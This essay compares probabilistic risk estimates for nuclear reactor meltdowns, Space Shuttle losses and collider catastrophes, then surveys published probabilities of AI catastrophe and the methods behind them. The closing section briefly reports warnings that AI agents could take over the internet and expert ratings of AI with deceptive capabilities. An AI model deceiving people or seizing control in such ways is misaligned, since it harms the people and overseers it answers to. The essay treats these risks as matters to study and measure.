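Every average in the table is about 3 to 9 times as high as 1 in 20,000. Whether luck could explain the difference depends mostly on whether Fukushima is counted as three melted reactors or as one accident. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of five or more melted reactors in the worldwide record would be about 0.4 per cent, but the chance of three or more accidents would be about 9 per cent.

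Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three, and neither count is quite right. Rasmussen's team gave a rate per reactor, and three reactors melted, which favours counting three. But the Poisson calculation assumes independent events, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so the intervals based on melted reactors are too narrow. This was another common-cause failure, this time of whole reactors instead of pumps.

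The comparison also depends on which reactors are counted. Chernobyl used a graphite-moderated design that Rasmussen's team never studied. The team also advised against extending its results this far, so a worldwide count over seven decades tests a broader claim than the team made. The study also didn't cover the reactors, none of them light water, that had the four partial melts in the last row: Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980.

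Researchers argued over these choices in print after Fukushima, when the world's reactors had accumulated about 14,500 reactor-years of operation. Counting the four reactors that melted down at Chernobyl and Fukushima gives one meltdown per 3,600 reactor-years or so, which would mean one about every eight years with 440 reactors running. Counting Chernobyl and Fukushima as two accidents doubles the interval to about 16 years. Other researchers objected that a simple average treats a 1960s prototype and a modern plant alike, even though operators and regulators had made changes after each accident.

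That is a reasonable objection, but we can't tell from the record how much those changes helped. American reactors have run for about 4,600 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. By the rule of three, that excludes only melt rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, at 95% confidence, and starting the count the day after an accident biases the estimate downward.

The study's central figure was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 5. The worldwide rate of 1 in 4,100 is close to the pessimistic end of the study's range. Robert Budnitz, the Lewis Committee member who went to work for the NRC, told an audience there in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". That is fair if the phrase allows for an error of a factor of 5, and it was a good estimate for an event that had never happened in a commercial light water reactor.

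EPRI's correction, which the reactor owners paid for, fits later experience much worse than the estimate from the government study, whose sponsor wanted good news. If EPRI's figure of 1 in 150,000 were right, the chance of even one core melt in the American record would be about 3 per cent, and the chance of three or more accidents worldwide would be about 1 in 2,600.

### The second attempt: NUREG-1150

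The NRC published NUREG-1150, a successor to the Rasmussen study, in December 1990. Sandia National Laboratories led the work, which took almost five years and cost $17 million. It covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, which the Rasmussen study had also covered.

The first draft came out in February 1987. Three formal reviews in the United States all found defects in the method, so the NRC had the teams improve the data and redo the analysis. A second draft followed in 1989, which the agency also sent out for review.

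The analysts also changed how they used expert opinion. For questions with little data, such as whether a containment building would survive a particular kind of core melt, they assembled panels of specialists. Each specialist studied the evidence and gave a range of possible values, with a probability for each. The analysts averaged these distributions and carried the result through the rest of the calculation.

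Suppose one expert puts the chance of a failure at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The square-root method that the Lewis Committee had criticized would give 1 in 1,000, which neither expert believes, and would hide their disagreement. Averaging gives about 1 in 200, and the published distribution has two humps, which shows that the experts disagreed but not which of them was right. The reviewers still had reservations about probabilities that rested mainly on divided opinion.

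Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis Committee, chaired the NRC's review committee for the second draft. Its nine members included Rasmussen, John Taylor of EPRI, and experts from West Germany, Sweden and Britain. The members were unpaid and held public meetings. But most had spent their careers in nuclear engineering or its regulation, and none had von Hippel's record as a public critic.

The Kouts committee called NUREG-1150 a good report and a step forward from the Rasmussen study. It also admitted that it could not repeat the analyses or assess whether the results were complete or correct. Unexplained assumptions in the documentation added to the difficulty. For example, in analyzing a station blackout at Surry, the analysts assumed that the plant could survive three more hours without instruments or controls after the batteries ran out.

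The NRC staff rewrote the first chapter in response to reviewers' comments to describe the study's limits better, according to *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3* (Taylor, 1991), which includes the comments and the staff's replies. After the Kouts review, the staff also planned to account for changes that the owner of the Zion plant in Illinois had promised to make to reduce the frequency of some important accidents.

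The staff did not accept every criticism. The committee noted that the analysts had put the chance of a reactor vessel rupture at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per year, then left it out of the analysis. The staff replied that the contribution from such a rupture was negligible. An outsider can at least read both sides and judge.

The most striking gap in NUREG-1150 was its omission of errors of commission, in which an operator makes matters worse, such as by turning off a pump that the reactor needs. Rasmussen's team had missed this kind of failure, which later occurred at Three Mile Island. More than ten years after that accident, NUREG-1150's analysts still had no method for it that they considered ready. They also omitted accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down or at low power, which the staff acknowledged might contribute significantly to core damage. For three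 of the five plants, they did not analyse earthquakes, fires or other external events.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards added that the study did not estimate the uncertainty in what happens after radioactive material escapes the containment building. The committee praised the study but wanted only people who thoroughly understood its limitations to use its results.

### The regulator's use of risk assessment and its critics

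From 1988 the NRC required the owner of every American plant to look for weaknesses in it, and all of them chose to use probabilistic risk assessment. In 1995 the commissioners said the agency should use such assessments more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside its older engineering rules. A 1998 guide explained how owners could use them to justify changes to their licence conditions. By 2016, according to Bartel, risk assessment played a major part in NRC regulation, but many of the older rules remained in force.

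The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the agency relied too much on the calculations. Its safety engineer, David Lochbaum, argued in 2000 that the assessments were too optimistic because they assumed that plants complied with safety rules and had no design faults, although owners reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems every year. He said they also ignored damage from ageing, underestimated workers' mistakes and left out the used fuel stored in pools.

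His best evidence came from comparing similar plants. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built to the same standardized design, yet their owners' estimates of the chance that certain events would damage the core differed by a factor of 10 to 20. Watts Bar in Tennessee first appeared 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, a plant of the same design with the same owner. After some recalculation, the difference fell to a factor of 2.

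Local equipment and procedures could explain part of such gaps. But when recalculation lowers a plant's figure that far relative to a sister plant's, the figure probably depended heavily on the analysts' choices. Lochbaum blamed the NRC for requiring the calculations without setting minimum standards for them.

The group campaigns on nuclear safety, so it too had a stake, and it chose examples that made the calculations look bad. Its complaint about standards was still strong, because the NRC was letting owners cut back on tests and inspections based on their own assessments, and owners save money when a calculation shows that a test is unnecessary.

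In 2004 the NRC published a guide to judging whether an assessment was good enough for such decisions. The guide addressed Lochbaum's complaint about standards, but he had also objected that outsiders could not check the work. The public could read the assessments that plant owners had submitted in the early 1990s, but few owners sent the NRC the new assessments they prepared when they later modified their plants.

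## Two estimates outside nuclear power: the Space Shuttle and the Large Hadron Collider

The Rasmussen study's figure for a core melt was probably too low by a factor of 3 to 5. NASA managers underestimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle by far more. They put it at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, but NASA lost 2 Shuttles in 135 flights, a rate about 1,500 times higher.

The first loss was *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

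### A count against a judgement

The engineers' figure was close to what past launches suggested. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Some of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because the Shuttle had two boosters, the risk of a booster failure on each launch was double the rate for a single rocket.

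NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no people. For a vehicle with a crew, they wrote in a 1985 safety analysis, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, but the engineers judged the chance of failure to be about 1 in 100.

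The managers also treated past success as evidence of safety. On flights before a leaking booster joint destroyed *Challenger*, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius, and a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers did not mean the beam to crack at all, so the crack shows that the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

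NASA loosened its rules for the main engines in a similar way. At first it wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it was certifying. When turbine blades in a fuel pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely.

### Four estimates for the same engines

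Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| The NASA managers to whom the Marshall engineers reported | 1 in 100,000 |

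Feynman's own figure came from test and flight records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, which gave a 1 in 500 chance per engine per flight. He took 1 in 500 as the minimum for a whole flight, before adding the risk from problems that engineers already knew about.

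The estimates appear to fall as the stake in a low figure rises, but they came mostly from informal interviews with an unknown number of people. The later record also does not show that the most independent person was the most accurate. No Shuttle was lost because of its main engines in 135 flights. The chance of such a record would be about 64 per cent if the Marshall engineers' figure were right, 26 per cent if the risk were 1 in 100 and 7 per cent if it were 2 in 100. The record cannot be used to choose between the two lowest estimates, since both would make it almost certain.

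### What the flights showed

The record is clearer for the Shuttle as a whole. The second loss came in 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth. With two losses in 135 flights, the method used above for core melts gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560 for the chance of loss per flight. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is well inside that interval. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

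Yet even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), whose lead author worked for NASA, used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at different stages of the programme. It found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after the two accidents had exposed its main causes. According to the space history site collectSPACE, NASA's Shuttle safety office put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of *Challenger*.

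At those odds, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one, and the chance of losing no more than that was about one in four, so the new figures are plausible but may be somewhat high. Ullian's raw count was surprisingly close to them, since two boosters that each fail 1 time in 24 would give a failure about once in 12 flights. The match is partly luck, because the boosters were only one source of danger, but it suggests that Feynman was wrong to set aside the failures of new designs. Cross and Vesely write in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that calculated risks usually come out too low for new rockets because analysts model a mature vehicle, although its builders have not yet found and fixed its early faults.

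### How far position explains the gap

That mistake could explain a factor of about 10, but not the factor of 1,000 between the managers' and engineers' estimates. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect NASA's funding, or that they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers.

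The Marshall engineers worked for the same agency as the managers and depended on the same budget, yet their figure for the engines was more than 300 times higher, so an interest in NASA's funding cannot explain the gap alone. The two groups also did different work. Managers had to defend budgets and launch schedules, while the engineers had to deal with the cracked blades. Rocketdyne's engineers knew about the blades too, and their much lower figure suggests that an employer's commercial interest can affect estimates even by people who know the hardware. Feynman interviewed the engineers after the accident, when it was easier to give a high figure, but that could hardly account for a factor of several hundred.

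NASA did better with the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Feynman considered this work of the highest quality. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

### Cosmic rays as evidence

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring beneath the French-Swiss border, to smash protons together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started up in September 2008, some critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. Nobody could estimate the chance of this by counting past disasters, because the first one would have destroyed the Earth.

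CERN's management asked five physicists to review the danger. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based their answer on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. A cosmic ray with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts or more hits the atmosphere at least as hard, in the sense that matters for making new particles, as two protons collide in the LHC. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays reach each square centimetre of the Earth per second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the number of collisions so far is roughly

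5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²².

The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors combined. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, has survived about a billion.

There is a gap in this argument, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC two protons meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay. For black holes the authors gave several further reasons for confidence:

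- Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC cannot make black holes at all, and it could do so only if space has extra dimensions.
- Physicists expect any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, although nobody has observed this radiation directly.
- Most black holes made this way would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would stop a charged one however fast it was moving, so the Earth's survival does count as evidence about them.
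- White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even an uncharged black hole, and those stars would not have lasted as long as they have if cosmic rays made dangerous ones.

### Who wrote the review and who checked it

Four of the five authors worked in CERN's theory division. The fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at an institute in Moscow, though an earlier version of the report had listed a CERN affiliation for him too. The argument about dense stars came from a longer paper by Steven Giddings, of the University of California, and Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) adds that CERN had granted Giddings a visiting position before he worked on the paper. Johnson argues that a drug company would face a scandal if it relied on a safety assessment by people with such ties to the company.

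The president of CERN's governing council then asked its scientific advisers for an independent opinion. Five of them, including a Nobel laureate, examined both papers, and the full committee endorsed their findings. Johnson shows that the wording became stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger". The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* described the result as a "safety proof" that excluded any possibility of danger from black holes. Finally, CERN (2008) quoted its director general telling the public that any suggestion of risk was "pure fiction". None of these later documents added evidence to justify the stronger claim.

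Outsiders could at least read the argument and attack it. Within seven weeks the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, who worked for the German government, posted a paper arguing that some risk remained. One of his objections used a black hole model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. Giddings and Mangano replied that he had applied the model inconsistently, and Casadio and Harms later co-wrote a paper arguing against the possibility of disaster. Plaga's other objection was that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass straight through white dwarfs. Johnson reported in 2009 that CERN had not answered this objection.

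Few people had both the training and the incentive to press such points. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists went there for their research. They also had a strong interest in not destroying the Earth, but that would lead them to guard only against dangers they took seriously.

### Kent on the Brookhaven collider

CERN's review gave no probability of disaster. Physicists had given several for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, the laboratory that had produced WASH-740. The fear was that the collider might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. In 1999 two groups used astronomical evidence to set upper limits on the risk. Brookhaven's director had appointed one group, and the other was made up of three theorists from CERN, which was planning similar experiments.

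The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that both groups had presented weak limits as reassuring. The CERN theorists put the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life below 2 × 10⁻⁸ and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied it by the world's population:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ people = 120 expected deaths.

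Kent thought that no government would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the population. But multiplying the two is an ordinary way to compare risks, and Kent said that the figure was a limit and that the true risk might well be zero.

The CERN theorists also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but a risk at their limit of 2 in a billion per year would mean a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The Brookhaven group made a similar mistake. It used the survival of the Moon to derive limits on the risk, one of them about 1 in 10,000, and wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group withdrew the phrase, tightened its limits tenfold and declined to say what risk was acceptable. It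 also stressed that it found the theoretical arguments convincing on their own. But in April 2003, when the collider was already running, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

Kent's broader complaint was that nobody had decided beforehand how small the risk had to be. The physicists the laboratories consulted had applied their own standards. Kent scaled up a British rule for radioactive waste and arrived at a limit far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. That number is debatable, partly because it ignores the benefits of research, as he conceded. His case for agreeing on a limit in advance and involving experts with no stake in the experiment does not depend on that number. Kent himself had received financial support from CERN while he worked on the paper.

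### The chance that the argument is wrong

In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent pointed out that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this problem as a formula. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the chance of a catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

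P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X* given *A*), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose it puts that risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

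(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the second part. The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. If it had been 10 per cent, the same assumptions would give a total of 9.99 per cent. Error bands like the Rasmussen study's do not cover this kind of mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left one reaction out of their model.

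The Brookhaven safety case also had a flaw, which went unnoticed until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the safety case had reached the right conclusion despite the flaw.

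### A guess inside the formula

One objection is that nobody knows the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues agree that this is the hardest term to estimate. The result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the claimed risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
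| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The range is too wide for the formula to produce a trustworthy estimate. It is more useful for finding out what someone must believe to accept a safety report's figure. In this example, they would have to believe that the risk was no more than about one in a million even if the report's argument failed. That is easy to believe about dropping a pencil, because nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, but believing it about a new kind of experiment requires a reason.

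*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to judge extreme risks, defends such guesses more generally, pointing out that engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on before the *Challenger* launch either, and that rough expert judgements are unavoidable when a decision has to be made. Both points are true, but they justify using a guess only if the person making it shows how much the result depends on it.

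Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of the collider killing all 6.5 billion people had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure and asked for more work before the collider started.

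### Several arguments for one conclusion

The physicists' best reply is that the case for the LHC's safety rested on several arguments. If Hawking radiation did not exist, they could still rely on the argument from electric charge, and if that failed too, on the survival of dense stars. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, would all fail only one time in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that having several arguments makes the case much stronger.

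But arguments can fail together, as the pumps in a reactor can. Kent had warned in a footnote that the theoretical and astronomical arguments were not independent, because the astronomical limits also relied on theory. Johnson notes that the data for five of the eight stars used in the white dwarf argument came from a single paper. Mangano co-wrote both the paper on dense stars and the review that relied on it, so one misconception could have affected both.

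The connection between the arguments makes a disaster less likely in one respect, though. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its electric charge without evaporating. Physicists explain both processes by very similar principles, so if they are wrong about evaporation, they are probably also wrong about the loss of charge, and the black hole would keep its charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same charged black holes, and the Earth would have stopped them without coming to harm.

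These arguments support a very low probability of catastrophe at the LHC, but not an extremely low one. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, although physicists never published such a figure. Suppose each safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster was still only 1 in 1,000 if all the arguments were wrong.CERN would then need 13 fully independent arguments to reach a total probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

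The LHC has operated safely since it began colliding protons in 2009. This is evidence against the critic Otto Rössler's calculation that the world might end slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions, but it does not rule out a slower catastrophe. Shortly before the LHC started, John Ellis of CERN told colleagues that within weeks they would know the safety review was right. But Giddings and Mangano had calculated that in a universe with five dimensions, a stable black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

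## Probabilities given for AI catastrophe and the methods behind them

CERN's reviewers published their arguments about the collider without giving a probability, whereas the best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe come from interviews and social media posts, usually with no calculation. People in the field call such a figure a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", but they disagree about what counts as doom. Two larger surveys of expert opinion appeared in 2026, and a few researchers have started to model particular AI risks, much as Rasmussen's team did for reactors.

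### What people at AI companies have said

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a much-quoted figure at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when the interviewer asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent and "really, really well" at 75 per cent.

It is unclear what Amodei's 25 per cent refers to. Axios explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while a post about the interview, quoted by Windows Central, worded the question as whether AI "ends in disaster". A disaster need not kill everyone, and Amodei set no date. His two figures add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for an outcome in between, so he was probably conveying a general attitude. A year later Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gave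 figures of 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei and 10 to 20 per cent for Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, without stating the question either man had answered.

In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic was then weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took the post for either a blunder or a sales pitch. As a safety researcher, Hubinger also has an interest in a high figure. But he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent AI under human control, an admission few companies would choose to make before a share sale.

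On 30 July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman of OpenAI for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman called the odds "very low" and declined to give even a range (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). He was in Washington to discuss AI policy with lawmakers and officials, who might have regulated his company more heavily if he had said 20 per cent.

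A commercial stake does not explain these answers very well. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and were both planning to sell shares, yet Amodei gave a high figure and Altman a low grade. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, similar to the numbers that company heads have given.

Many of the warnings come without a probability. In September 2026 Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). "Might" could mean 1 per cent or 60 per cent, so nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether he was right.

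### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey covered 24 areas of risk, and each expert rated only the areas they knew. For each area they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

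Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent in 18 of the 24 areas. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, that estimate fell to 12 per cent, but five areas stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more.

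These numbers look alarming partly because the researchers defined a catastrophe broadly. More than a million deaths would count, but so would more than $100 billion of damage or civilization-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy, so an expert could predict a catastrophe in which nobody died. An expert could also read the $100 billion as the damage from one disaster or as the total over five years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025, so five such years would already come to about $100 billion. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after realizing that some of the risks already did more damage than that every year.

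It is also tempting to combine the 18 figures. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent.

But the risks are not independent. A cyberweapon designed by AI would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and a race between companies could make several risks worse at once. If the same few events accounted for all the answers, the true total could be little more than the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a total and warn against inferring one.

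They also admit that their experts may be more worried than most. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks and a form on which people could nominate themselves. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably take the subject seriously, and each expert rated their own speciality. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but it is unclear which answer the bank would have preferred.

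The 21.5 per cent average has a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4, which shows roughly how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. The true probability could lie outside that interval, because similar experts may all share the same mistake. The researchers say in a footnote that their figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The first takeaway on the study's public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caution, and its heading states that 18 risk areas "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. The Rasmussen study's Executive Summary also left out important qualifications, but those omissions made its findings more reassuring.

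### A panel with forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists three groups of respondents: AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* reports that the foundation recommended a $1,071,000 grant to create the expert panel, as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. The panel's figures for a global catastrophe are fairly low, although a funder with that interest might prefer frightening answers.

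Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered for two different futures. In the first, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the second, by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these results for the median expert:

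| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is true of the later dates, but by 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Neither row is an overall forecast, which would also depend on how likely each kind of progress is.

Even the higher row is well below Hubinger's estimate. He gave extinction more than a 10 per cent chance within a decade. The median expert gave half that chance to a disaster well short of extinction, over a period more than twice as long, and only if AI progressed rapidly.

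The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent.

### How the choice of people and words changes the answer

Superforecasters tend to give much lower figures than AI experts for the worst outcomes. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2 and 12 per cent. But on the smaller event in the 2026 survey, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. The two groups seem to agree that AI will do serious harm but disagree about how severe it could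 be.

Nobody knows whether the experts or the superforecasters are better at judging the probability of an AI catastrophe. The experts know more about AI, but people who expect it to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. The superforecasters have good records, but only on questions that resolved within a few years.

An organizer can greatly change a panel's average estimate by choosing whom to invite. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people recruited because they disagreed. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. A panel with equal numbers from each group would average about 10 per cent, and one with nine skeptics for every concerned member would average about 2 per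 cent.

The choice of average also affects the reported probability. If eight of ten experts say 2 per cent and the other two say 80 per cent, the mean is 17.6 per cent and the median is 2 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, but Saeri and colleagues report means, and they found that their experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Their figures might have been much lower if they had used medians.

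The wording of a question can change the answers even among similar people. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers and randomly assigned them differently worded questions, according to its *FAQ* on the survey. Some estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the probability that humans would be unable to control AI and that this would cause the same result, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause presumably made the disaster easier to imagine.

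The two 2026 surveys are also hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 25 per cent chance that AI would, by any means, kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance to each of 18 separate areas, although their threshold was one million deaths or the same $100 billion of damage. The Delphi survey's broader definition, which included harm to democracy and privacy, may explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from who took part and how the researchers averaged their answers.

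### Whether to give a number at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known case against using such numbers. A good probability estimate comes from either counting similar cases, as car insurers do, or working from a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method is available for human extinction caused by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which looks more precise than it is when expressed as a number.

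Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a forecaster's past success makes their estimate of AI catastrophe reliable, because nobody can check forecasts of very rare events. If one person says 1 per cent, another says 0.01 per cent, and nothing happens, both look right. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent questions of this kind, all without a disaster, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the first person's figures were too high. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

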